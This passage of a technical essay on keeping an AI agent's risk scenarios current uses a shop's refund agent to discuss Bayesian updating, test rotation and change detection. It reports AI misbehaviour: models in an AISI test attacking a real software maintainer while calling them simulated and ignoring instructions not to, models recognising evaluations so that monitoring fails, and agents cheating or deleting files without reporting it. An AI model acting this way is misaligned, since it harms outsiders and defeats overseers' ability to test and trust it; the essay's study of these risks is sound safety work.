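Any of these changes can happen without scenario drift, either because the change does not affect the risk of harm or because the shop updates the list immediately. A statistical test on the agent's inputs therefore cannot establish scenario drift, and somebody has to compare the list with what the agent now does.

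A change in the monitor is easy to mistake for a change in the agent, because both make the number of flags jump. The shop can tell them apart by running the old and new versions of the monitor on the same 500 logged episodes. If the new version flags more of them, the change in the monitor accounts for at least part of the jump.

### Four cases that test the definition

Suppose the shop lets the agent issue store credit, and some customers find they can claim the same credit twice by opening two chats. Scenarios A, B and C don't cover this, because they describe payments to the wrong account, attachments with hidden instructions and records that disappear. A new use that no scenario covers is the clearest case of scenario drift.

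The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests use deliberately permissive conditions, partly to learn whether people could misuse the models for cyberattacks. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI concluded that harm can come from agents exceeding their authorised scope as well as from deliberate misuse, and called this "a shift in the risk landscape".

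A scenario can also remain accurate while its threshold stops making sense. Scenario B requires staff to see a flagged case by 9 a.m. Suppose the shop chose that time because its bank sent each night's refunds at 10 a.m., which left an hour to stop a bad one. If the bank introduces instant payments, the money is gone by 2 a.m., but the agent still passes the flagging part of its test. Neither the agent nor its customers have changed, so the definition covers this case only if "use" includes the systems around the agent. It should, because the effect on the shop is the same.

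A third kind of mismatch arises when a scenario becomes impossible. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission to delete order records, scenario C can no longer happen as described, yet it stays at the top of the list with an expected loss of $2,000. An employee who keeps testing for it has less time to test store credit. This is also scenario drift. The shop can mark C as inactive, record the reason and reactivate it if the permission changes. Deleting the entry would be unwise, because an agent that can still edit records could overwrite them with blanks, and an engineer might restore the permission next year without knowing why someone had removed it.

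There is some evidence that practical obstacles are a poor substitute for good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight models, run for AISI after the July incident, in 100 simulated scenarios that offered an opportunity to attack an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted the last step of an attack, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical barriers rather than the attack being wrong. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted it in 7% and 32% of runs. An assessor who had retired the risk scenario after GPT-5.5 made zero attempts would have missed this increase.

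The hardest case for the definition is a scenario that the model can now identify as a test. Suppose all the shop's test claims come from a customer called Jane Sample, and a new model behaves correctly whenever it sees that name. The scenario's description is still correct, since real fraudsters still send doctored receipts, but the test is out of date. This becomes scenario drift when the shop uses the test result to lower its likelihood estimate for the scenario, because the list then describes how the agent treats Jane Sample rather than real customers.

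### Models that recognise a test

AISI's investigation of its own incident shows how much this can complicate a result. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the episode without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from shortly before the attack, removed its misleading wording and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person. They then had several models continue from that point with simulated tools.

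Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the last step of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or fewer for the three Anthropic models released after it. The improvement was limited to Anthropic, as OpenAI's rates rose over successive models.

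Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or its newer models were better at recognising the test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended). The newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

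Other experiments make recognition of being tested a plausible cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by adding passages about being tested to its reasoning or removing them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, though it doesn't show how much of the fall from 60% to 1% or less came from recognition.

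By December the problem had worsened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a researcher would have only 40 runs in every 1,000 without this suspicion to compare with the others, and those 40 might differ in other ways too.

Recognising a test can also distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model believed nothing was real. Mythos 5 also held that belief in real use in July, and OpenAI has recorded it in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

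A model can rely on poor clues when judging whether it is being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, about 12% of its answers cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although that was the correct year. The shop's agent might therefore still suspect a test even if the shop replaced Jane Sample with a realistic name. Basing test claims on recent real ones, as Williams and colleagues did with conversations, removes many clues but does not guarantee that the agent will take the claims as real.

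All these results come from cybersecurity challenges, which look much more like tests than a refund claim does. They still show that an unchanged scenario can lose its value. The same kind of task that revealed a serious fault in one model produced a nearly uninterpretable score for models released within months of that model.

### Why quiet indicators are weak evidence

The case for revising the list even when nothing seems wrong rests on four premises.

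1. The shop sets its priorities from the scenario list, so an unlisted harm gets no tests, no indicator and no staff time.
2. The shop wrote the list for an earlier version of the agent and for earlier uses.
3. The agent and its uses change.
4. Indicators derived from the list count only what is on the list.

If all four hold, the shop could follow its priorities faithfully, see no alarm and overlook its largest risk.

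The priorities come from a list written at a particular time, so how much the argument matters depends on how quickly the agent and its work change. The mix of work in Claude Code shifted noticeably within six months, and an agent that learns from every claim could change faster still. But a shop that used a dated model version, kept no memory and sold the same products might safely leave its list alone for a year. The argument is a reason to check the list, but it doesn't establish how often.

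The premise about indicators is the easiest to challenge, because most organisations also watch for things that no scenario mentions. AISI discovered its July incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. This general warning sign revealed a harm that the tests had not been designed to measure. Searching the shop's episodes for unlisted harms can work the same way.

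Even so, broad monitoring can miss problems too. A monitor that looks for unusual data transfers won't detect a customer who claims the same store credit twice, and one that reads the agent's reasoning may accept a bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A broad search that finds nothing therefore gives the shop only a little evidence about store credit, but that is still more than it gets when the indicators for A, B and C show nothing unusual.

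### Whether general scenarios last longer

A scenario written in general terms may not need much revision. "The agent gives something of value to a person who is not entitled to it" would have covered refunds last year, covers store credit now and will probably cover whatever the shop introduces next. Bass, Clements and Kazman's general scenarios have this advantage, as do the eleven in Lu and colleagues' catalogue.

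A risk scenario worded in general terms may last for years, and it is a useful prompt when the shop adds a feature, because staff can ask how the old harm might occur in a new form. However, the shop cannot test or rank a scenario at that level. It needs an indicator, a threshold, a likelihood and a loss. These depend on details that change, so the concrete version that staff use goes out of date. For example, an indicator that counts refunds to unfamiliar accounts will not register a duplicated store credit, even though the general scenario covers both.

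A list of broadly worded risk scenarios can also hide drift. If every incident fits under "the agent makes a costly mistake", the shop will never find an incident that its list doesn't cover, and nothing will prompt it to look more closely.

### Keeping results comparable

Frequently revising scenarios can make results from different dates impossible to compare. Suppose the agent fails 3% of 1,000 test claims in March. In June the shop writes 1,000 new claims, and a new version of the agent fails 5% of them. The agent may have become worse, or the claims may be harder.

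The shop could find out by also giving the June claims to the March version. If that version failed 8% of them, the new agent would be better and the claims would be harder. But the supplier may have retired the March model by then, making the comparison impossible. An organisation that controls its own model can keep old versions, but one that rents a model needs something else that stays constant to compare against.

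A reasonable compromise is to keep two sets of tests. The core set stays fixed for perhaps a year, so that the shop can compare successive versions of the agent on identical claims. To keep the rotating set in line with current use, the shop replaces half of it each quarter with claims based on new features and recent episodes and incidents. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from year to year so that they can tell a harder paper from a weaker group of students.

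Comparing the two sets can also reveal a problem that neither shows alone. If failures on the core set fall from 3% to 1% while failures on equally difficult rotating claims stay at 5%, the agent has probably improved only on familiar material. Employees may have adjusted the prompt until the core claims passed, or the model may recognise them.

Dividing 2,000 claims between two sets makes the margin of error on each about 40% wider than for a single set of 2,000. The core set will go out of date by design, so the shop should decide in advance when to replace it, and run the old and new core sets side by side once on the same agent. If staff take new claims for the rotating set only from incidents that their existing indicators found, that set will have the same blind spots as the list.

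AISI had to revise its tests more drastically. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. Before resuming them, it restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed their design. These changes were plainly justified, but they may prevent direct comparison of results from before and after the pause.

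### How a shared set of scenarios ages

The shop might prefer to rely on scenarios that a specialist maintains. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios and had results for 20 models at the start of December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deletes a file that another team is still using and doesn't report it.

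The results are public, but Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This should slow the ageing that occurs when models do well because they have already seen the questions, but a model can still recognise the style of a test. AISI generated its 100 scenarios for its own investigation, and newer models often suspected their purpose anyway.

A fixed set of scenarios also becomes less useful as models improve. In the 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is clear, but if a later model cheated in 0.4% of runs, it would take a great many runs to show that it was better than Astra. Developers could make real improvements, or introduce new faults, that would barely change the score.

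The scenarios may also become less relevant to how people use agents. The deleted-file scenario matters as long as agents have permission to delete from shared storage. If most companies withdrew that permission, a model's score on the task would be a weaker measure of its risk in practice. Because the items are private, outsiders would find it hard to judge when they had become less relevant. Publishing the items would solve this problem but bring back the risk that models are trained on them.

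The tracker is too new to show how quickly its 25 scenarios will age, but Gray Swan already revises other parts of its testing. Its benchmark for hidden instructions has reached version 2.0. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try new attacks, so the competitions serve as a kind of rotating test set. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. This rate is not directly comparable with an earlier competition's, because the attackers, their methods and the models all differ. A shop choosing a supplier should therefore compare scores only within the same version or competition, and treat them as evidence about the model, not about the shop's own refund agent.

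### Measures of scenario drift

The shop could track drift with the few simple measures in this table. Only the last comes from published work. The others are suggestions that would need a trial on a working agent before anyone relied on them.

| Measure | Calculation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Live episodes in which at least one scenario could occur, divided by all live episodes | Suggestion |
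| Unmatched incidents | Incidents that fit no scenario, divided by all known incidents | Suggestion |
| Age of assumptions | Time since someone last confirmed each assumption behind a scenario | Suggestion |
| Difference in stated test awareness | How often the model mentions being tested in evaluations, compared with real use | Published |

Coverage is the share of episodes that match the circumstances of at least one scenario, whether or not the harm occurs. An episode counts for scenario A if the agent sends a refund, even if the money goes to the right account. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 daily episodes involve a refund, an attachment or an edited record, and the rest are questions about opening hours. If 60 refund claims a day are replaced by store credit claims that involve none of these three, coverage falls from 95% to 89%.

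The same fall could result from 60 more questions about opening hours, so an employee still has to read some of the unmatched episodes. One vague scenario would also inflate the figure to 100%. Even without a vague scenario, 100% would not mean that the list covered every harm. For example, five refunds on a single order would all count as matches for scenario A, although A describes a wrong account, not repeated payment.

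The share of unmatched incidents is closer to what the shop wants to know, but it rests on very few cases. On the shop's starting figures, scenarios A, B and C together produce about eight incidents in 30 days. Even if 30% of incidents matched no scenario, there would be about a 6% chance that all eight matched one. A more serious weakness is that the indicators for A, B and C find only incidents of those types, so a shop that relied on them alone to learn of incidents would record a share of zero however outdated its list was. The shop should calculate the share separately for incidents found through complaints, bank checks or random reading.

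To track the age of assumptions, the shop would record each scenario's assumptions and when someone last checked them. For scenario A, these would include the average loss of $500, and for scenario B, the time at which the bank sends payments. The record takes little work to keep and would help staff find the entries that a change affects. But age is a weak sign of error. The $500 figure could still be correct after two years, or it could be wrong two days after a check because the shop has started selling laptops. Employees can also update the date without checking anything. The number of changes to the model, tools and products since the last check is probably a better guide than the number of days.

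The published measure covers only test recognition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a second model to count how often Beam, a language model, mentions being tested, and compares the rate in safety evaluations with the rate in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to bypass Beam's safeguards. A much higher rate in the evaluations would have suggested that they were unrealistic.

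A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, however, as the report on Beam acknowledges. Mythos 5 suggested unprompted that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what their scenarios were for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment evaluation. Some of the difference may come from the question, which invited the model to think about the scenarios' purpose.

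A more direct method is to give the model a mixture of test and real transcripts and ask it to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was 0.83 across all transcripts and 0.95 for agent transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, these scores do not show whether they make it during ordinary work. The earlier transcripts needed replacing, so *EvalDetectBench* adds tests from current models' safety documentation and a wider range of real use.

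## Changing the order of priorities

Even when the three scenarios still describe the right harms, their order may be wrong. Suppose the refund agent runs for 30 days and handles 30,000 episodes. It sends three refunds to the wrong account (scenario A), obeys four hidden instructions (B) and deletes no order records (C). The starting list ranked the scenarios C, A, B, and its figures implied about 6 misdirected refunds, 1.5 obeyed instructions and 0.3 deletions in that time. Some of the difference is due to chance, so the shop needs a rule for how much to adjust each estimate based on the observed count.

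### From counts to new estimates

Let λ be the true number of events per 10,000 episodes. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the number of events n in t units of 10,000 episodes follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing exactly n is proportional to λⁿ exp(−λt). The shop doesn't know λ, but it can express its belief as a Gamma(a, b) distribution, which is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) and has the mean a/b. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, and the product is another Gamma distribution:

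Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a + n, b + t), with mean (a + n) / (b + t)

The calculation treats the shop's earlier opinion, called the prior, as a record of *a* events in *b* units of operation. The larger *b* is, the less new data changes the estimate. In this example, *t* is 3, and the priors are invented to match the starting list.

| Scenario | Prior | Events | Updated belief | Mean rate per 10,000 episodes | Expected loss per 10,000 episodes |
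|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund to the wrong account | Gamma(4, 2) | 3 | Gamma(7, 5) | 2 → 1.4 | $1,000 → $700 |
| B: hidden instruction | Gamma(1, 2) | 4 | Gamma(5, 5) | 0.5 → 1.0 | $750 → $1,500 |
| C: deleted order records | Gamma(0.1, 1) | 0 | Gamma(0.1, 4) | 0.1 → 0.025 | $2,000 → $500 |

The new order is B, A, C. Scenario C has fallen from first place to last because nothing happened.

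The same distributions show how confident the shop should be in the new order. The probability that B costs more than A on average rose from 32% to 89% over the 30 days. There is still about a 10% chance that C costs more than B.

These figures depend on the events being independent. If one fraudster sent all four doctored receipts, counting them as one event would put B at $600, and A would rank first. Someone should therefore read the four cases before the shop changes its priorities.

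### What 30 quiet days prove

If the true rate of deletions is λ, the chance of seeing none in t units is exp(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt is about 3, so seeing none rules out only rates above 3/t, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the shop, 3/t is one deletion per 10,000 episodes. At $20,000 per deletion, a month without deletions is compatible with an expected loss of up to $20,000 per 10,000 episodes, 40 times the updated estimate and ten times the original. To rule out rates above the original 0.1 per 10,000 episodes, the shop would need 300,000 episodes without a deletion, or 300 days.

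The $500 therefore depends heavily on the prior. Gamma(0.1, 1) has a mean of 0.1, but it puts more than half its probability on rates below 0.001, which is one deletion in 27 years. Gamma(1, 10) has the same mean but gives such low rates much less weight. With that prior, the same quiet month would leave C at about $1,540, still in first place, just ahead of B. Both priors match the 0.1 on the starting list, so that number alone doesn't identify which one the shop meant. It is worth recording the whole prior and repeating the calculation with at least one other.

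Estimates for rare harms also change sharply after a single event. If the agent had deleted records once in the 30 days, the mean under the original prior would have been 0.275 instead of 0.025, and C would have ranked first, with an expected loss of $5,500.

### Three ways to rank

The shop could rank scenarios by a pessimistic estimate of loss, or by how much it would gain from learning more about each one, instead of by expected loss.

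| Scenario | Mean expected loss | 95% upper bound | Value of knowing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 | $1,180 | $55 |
| B | $1,500 | $2,750 | $155 |
| C | $500 | $2,900 | $360 |

All amounts are per 10,000 episodes. Given the prior and the data, the true expected loss has a 5% chance of exceeding the upper bound. C ranks narrowly first by this bound. If the shop used the counts alone, without its priors, the bounds would be about $1,290 for A, $4,580 for B and $20,000 for C.

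The last column assumes that the shop could prevent each harm completely with a safeguard that costs 20% more than the harm's mean expected loss, which makes $840 for A, $1,800 for B and $600 for C. On current estimates, none of these safeguards is worth buying. But deletions (C) might be common enough to justify the $600, and a shop that knew their true rate would buy the safeguard only if they were. Averaged over all the rates the shop considers possible, knowing the true rate would save it about $360 per 10,000 episodes. For misdirected refunds (A), it would save only $55, because their rate is already fairly well known. Real tests give imperfect knowledge, so they are worth less than these amounts.

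Ranking by the mean is sensible for a business that can absorb any single loss and wants the lowest total cost over several years. Ranking by the upper bound suits a business that a $20,000 loss would seriously damage. However, it keeps any severe harm with little evidence near the top, so a list with 50 imaginable catastrophes would put all 50 above the fraud that happens every week. The value of information helps in choosing what to investigate, but not much in choosing what to fix, because a harm with a large and exactly known cost would score zero.

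The shop can use different orders for different decisions. It could rank the scenarios by the mean when spending money on safeguards, which puts B first, and by the value of information when allocating testing time, which puts C first. For example, it could test C by running 30,000 simulated claims against a copy of the order database, where a deletion would do no harm.

### Updating the loss per event

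Consequences need updating as well as rates. If the three misdirected refunds averaged $900, and the shop gives its old figure of $500 the weight of ten refunds, the new average is about $590. Scenario A then costs about $830 per 10,000 episodes instead of $700. Often the shop can update its estimate without waiting for an event, since it can see from its price list that laptops will raise the average refund.

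The $20,000 for C is a guess about the cost of recovery, because there are no deletions to average. The shop can check it by deleting some records from a copy of the database and restoring them from the nightly backup. Suppose this takes an afternoon and shows that the likely loss is $4,000. The mean expected loss for C falls to $100, and the highest expected loss consistent with the quiet month falls from $20,000 to $4,000. Another 90 days without a deletion would have lowered that upper limit only to $5,000.

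### When the counts mislead

A scenario's count may be zero because a guardrail blocked every attempt. Suppose the agent tried to delete records 12 times in the 30 days and a guardrail stopped it each time. The shop has lost nothing, and C still belongs low on the list of priorities for new spending. Without the guardrail, however, those 12 attempts would have meant four deletions per 10,000 episodes and an expected loss of $80,000. An employee who saw only C's low rank might suggest removing the guardrail to speed up the agent. The shop can prevent this mistake by keeping two figures for each scenario, one with the present safeguards and one without them.

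Reports are also uneven, because customers rarely complain about money they were not owed. If people report only a fraction q of the events, the effective exposure is qt, and the update becomes Gamma(a + n, b + qt). If customers report half of all misdirected refunds, the mean for A is 7/3.5, or 2 per 10,000 episodes, the same as before the month began. The apparent improvement from $1,000 to $700 disappears. If nobody ever reports a certain harm, q is zero and a lack of reports should not change the estimate.

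The shop could estimate q by phoning a random sample of customers. It should also record how much time staff spend looking for each harm. A scenario at the top of the list gets more attention, so staff find more cases of it, which keeps it at the top.

The record also becomes less informative if the supplier replaces the model on day 31. One remedy, a power prior, counts old events and old exposure at a reduced weight w, which gives Gamma(a + wn, b + wt). With a weight of one quarter, the expected losses become about $1,140 for C, $1,090 for B and $860 for A. Scenario C returns to first place because the reassuring month counts for less, even though there is no evidence against the new model.

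No formula gives the right weight. The shop could give the old and new models the same test claims and keep more of the old evidence if they behave alike. That would work reasonably well for common mistakes, but a few thousand claims would show almost nothing about deletions. The shop may also need to revise the original priors, since they came from an assessment of the old model.

Counting exposure in episodes can cause a related error. If only 5% of episodes involve editing the database, the quiet month contained 1,500 opportunities for C. A new feature that made the agent edit records in half of all episodes would raise C's rate per episode tenfold, even if each edit was as safe as before.

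### Grades instead of numbers

Many organisations avoid these calculations by grading likelihood and consequence as low, medium or high and reading the priority from a grid called a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose the shop rates likelihood as medium from 0.1 to one event per 10,000 episodes and high above that. It rates the loss per event as medium from $1,000 to $10,000 and high above that. A harm that happens 0.9 times per 10,000 episodes and costs $9,000 each time is medium on both scales and costs $8,100 per 10,000 episodes. A harm that happens 1.1 times per 10,000 episodes and costs $1,100 each time has a high likelihood and a medium loss, so it gets a higher priority, although it costs only $1,210 over the same number of episodes.

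Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, as on the shop's list. The grid also would not have shown the month's main change, because B's rate doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 but stayed in the medium band.

Grades are still useful when there are no counts, as with most scenarios that architects discuss before a system exists. Once the shop has counts, it loses information by converting them into grades.

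### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators need to estimate how likely a meltdown is before one happens. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed an early study of reactor risk recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of operating data, and the inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion. This led to a programme that analyses accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage.

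According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor first checks operators' event reports against fixed criteria and discards about 85% of them. An analyst reviews the rest, using a detailed risk model of the plant if necessary. If something like a loss of outside power has occurred, the analyst calculates the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was only out of order, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted.

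An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. If the result is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The analysis covers everything that was wrong at the time, including equipment out of service for planned maintenance, so it can reveal combinations that separate reviews would miss. Analysts also use what they learn to correct the plant models.

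In 2024 operators filed 165 reports, and the NRC identified ten precursors, one of which had no report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) also covers the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count of events would have shown very poorly where the risk was concentrated.

The shop could treat its 12 refused deletions in the same way. If tests suggest that the guardrail lets one attempt in 100 through, the 12 attempts amount to 0.12 expected deletions in 30,000 episodes, or 0.04 per 10,000. The expected loss, now based on 12 observations instead of none, is then $800, which moves C above A.

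Precursors are most useful if the underlying risk model is current. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes a "living" probabilistic safety assessment as one that analysts update as necessary to reflect the plant's present design and operation. The assessment's documentation must also link each part of the model to information about the plant or to a stated assumption. On the day its bank introduced instant transfers, the shop could use such links to find every scenario that depends on slow ones. Under NRC rules as of 2009, a company with a combined licence to build and run a reactor had to complete a risk assessment before loading fuel and then maintain and upgrade it.

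The comparison with agents is limited in several ways, one of which is that reactors change slowly. In its ten-year review, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences, so old evidence remained useful. By contrast, a new model can change an agent's behaviour within months, as happened when GPT-5.5's successors attempted more attacks than it had.

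The conditional probabilities are also much harder to obtain for an agent than for a plant. A plant model combines components whose failures engineers have recorded for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of a refund agent, and the guardrail's failure rate of one in 100 would come from the shop's own tests. The shop cannot assume that its safeguards fail independently either, because a hidden instruction that works on the agent may also work on a guardrail built on a similar model.

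The precursor programme does not cover deliberate attacks, because the NRC leaves security-related reports out of it. Scenario B, now the shop's top priority, is a deliberate attack. The programme also relies on compulsory reports and on analysts who are independent of licensing, whereas the shop would be judging its own near misses.

### Estimating hidden risks automatically

An employee can do the arithmetic for three scenarios in a spreadsheet, but some researchers want software to estimate the risk continuously and respond by itself. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system that monitors an agent's inputs and outputs without access to its internals. It attributes risk to three sources: the training or reference data, the hardware and the model. Each source has a slowly changing hidden state, which nobody can observe directly, so the software infers it from behaviour. A fourth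 state changes quickly and represents ordinary variation in an interaction, which should help the software distinguish one odd conversation from a lasting fault.

For every interaction, the system predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with what did happen, updates its estimates of the hidden states, and converts these estimates into a risk rating between 0 and 1 for each source. If a rating exceeds its limit, the system intervenes, for example by blocking a data source, switching to a safer model or requiring human approval. The system then updates its own model and its rule for choosing interventions.

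Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The software assigns a 96% probability to a cautious reply, but the assistant answers a question about combining two medicines by saying that no special review is needed. The surprise is −log(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. The software rates the data risk at 0.977, the hardware risk at 0.011 and the model risk at 0.036. Because the data risk exceeds 0.9, the software disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It then forecasts that the data risk will fall to 0.02.

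Every number in the example is invented, including the effect of the intervention, so the fall to 0.02 is an assumption. The forecast chance of another overconfident reply barely changes, from 4% before the incident to 3.9% after the intervention. Banerjee and Raju state that they have not yet validated the system experimentally, and the many theorems they prove about it depend on demanding conditions. For instance, the limit on how long it takes to detect a lasting rise in risk assumes that the software has the new trend from the moment the change begins. The shop's main difficulty is that its software lacks this information.

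The division into sources also fits the refund agent poorly. Hidden instructions may have doubled because more fraudsters discovered the shop, and none of the three sources represents fraudsters. The software might attribute the increase to the model and replace it to no effect. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add further sources. They also sensibly suggest testing the ratings by degrading one component on purpose and checking that its rating rises while the others stay fairly steady. Even if the ratings passed this test, the shop could not use them to order its priorities until somebody had connected them to losses. In the example, 0.977 is the probability that a hidden quantity is above zero, so a source with a lower rating could do more damage.

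### Scoring single actions

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, describe a framework that scores an action before the agent carries it out. A language model, a person or a record of earlier decisions supplies a score s between 0 and 1 for each dimension of risk d, such as privacy or reversibility, in each relevant context c. The framework combines these into a weighted average:

γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_(c|d) s_(c,d)) / Σ_d u_d

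Here u_d is the weight of a dimension, and p_(c|d) is the weight of a context within it. The "gamma score" is unrelated to the Gamma distribution. In the sample settings, the agent may proceed on its own if the score is below 30, needs some safeguard from 30 up to 60, and must refer the action to a person at 60 or above.

An average can hide a serious risk. Suppose a refund scores 0.1 on four equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on the fifth because the payment is irreversible. The overall score is 28, low enough for automatic approval. Satta Chiris and Mishra add a measure of how concentrated the risk is, which would be 72 out of 100 here, and recommend a targeted review in such cases. An operator who used only the three bands would miss this warning.

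The sample case is an agent that fills in sign-up forms on websites. When it tries to submit personal data to a site it has no reason to trust, the action scores 58, so the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity. The case shows how the procedure would run, but it doesn't test whether the actions that cause harm get high scores.

The shop could not use these scores directly to reorder its scenarios, because they don't measure how often a harm happens or how much it costs. It could use the weekly number of payments that score above 60 as one more indicator. But it would have to watch for outdated scores, because the framework saves time by reusing the stored score when an action exactly matches an earlier one. A payment that was easy to reverse last year might keep its old score even if it is now irreversible.

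The framework can also relax its checks as a user keeps approving similar actions. But by the rule of three, 30 approvals in a row without a problem exclude only problem rates above about 10%, and they are even weaker evidence if the user has stopped reading before approving.

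## When and how to re-evaluate the architecture

The shop should re-evaluate the architecture when any scenario's expected loss exceeds a set amount, such as $1,200 per 10,000 episodes, rather than when a scenario reaches the top of the list. Hidden instructions (scenario B) now rank first for the refund agent, but they would rank first even if their expected loss had stayed at $750, because the estimates for A and C fell to $700 and $500. The ranking therefore doesn't show the worrying change, which is that B's expected loss doubled to $1,500.

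### Four kinds of trigger

A date, a declared change or an incident can also start a re-evaluation, and each kind of trigger has a different blind spot.

| Trigger | Example at the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The shop reviews the architecture every 90 days | Anything that happens between reviews, until the next one |
| Declared change | An engineer adds a tool or edits the prompt | Changes nobody announces, such as a supplier's update, a lesson in the agent's memory or a new kind of fraud |
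| Indicator threshold | The expected loss from a scenario passes $1,200 | Harms without an indicator, and changes too small or slow to stand out |
| Incident | The bank confirms a fraud | Harms nobody reports, and any chance to prevent the first loss |

With a review every 90 days, a change that begins at a random time goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. If the change doubled B's expected loss from $750 to $1,500, that delay would cost the shop about $3,400. Monthly reviews would cut the cost to about $1,100 but triple the work. Scheduled reviews are still worth keeping because they happen even when nobody has noticed anything, giving staff a regular chance to find a missing scenario.

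A declared change gives the earliest warning, since the shop can check the new version before customers use it. But staff may not bother to declare small edits, and small edits add up, as they did in ChatGPT's sycophantic update. The shop could re-evaluate the architecture after every tenth edit, however minor the edits were.

Incidents are the most convincing evidence, but waiting for one is expensive when a single deletion (C) costs $20,000. The shop can lower the threshold for re-evaluation by counting near misses, such as a deletion the guardrail refused, as incidents.

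The amount of re-evaluation can depend on the trigger. An edited prompt might require an hour's check of the scenarios it could affect, while a confirmed fraud might require AgentArcEval's full cycle of revising the scenarios and analysing the design against them. Laws and company policies can add further triggers.

### Detecting changes nobody announces

In conventional change management, an engineer releases new code, a record shows colleagues exactly what changed, and a review follows. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that this fails for agents because suppliers update models, outside tools stop behaving as documented, and memory accumulates without anybody filing a change. Iyer recommends replacing the change record with a change detector and naming an owner who has the authority to freeze the agent when the detector goes off.

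Much of a detector for the refund agent could be simple software that computes a short code, called a hash, every night from the prompt, the guardrail rules, the tool descriptions and the model's version name. Any edit to these would change the hash, so the shop would learn of an undeclared edit by the next morning. The shop could track the agent's memory with a daily list of what it had stored. The hash would stay the same if the supplier changed the model but kept its version name, or if a new kind of fraud appeared, so the shop would still need its indicators and test claims.

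Iyer modelled three kinds of team rather than observing real ones. For each failure, a team received a score from 0 to 2 for each of detection, containment and escalation. The team that runs autonomous agents scored two or less out of six on five of 15 failures. The conventional and mixed teams never scored that low on the failures that could happen to them. When Iyer gave the agent team named owners for three neglected areas (the behaviour of tools, chains of actions, and the handover of results to other teams), all five low scores rose above two without any new detector. The model therefore supports naming owners more directly than building detectors.

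It also assumes that such teams lack these owners, and Iyer says the main finding fails without this assumption. Three engineering managers recognised nearly all the failures as real or plausible, but three people are too few to show how often teams miss silent changes.

### Rollback, guardrail or redesign

A rollback restores an earlier version of the agent. A tighter guardrail blocks more of what the current version does, and a redesign changes the components or the connections between them. The cause of B's rise determines which of these responses would be justified.

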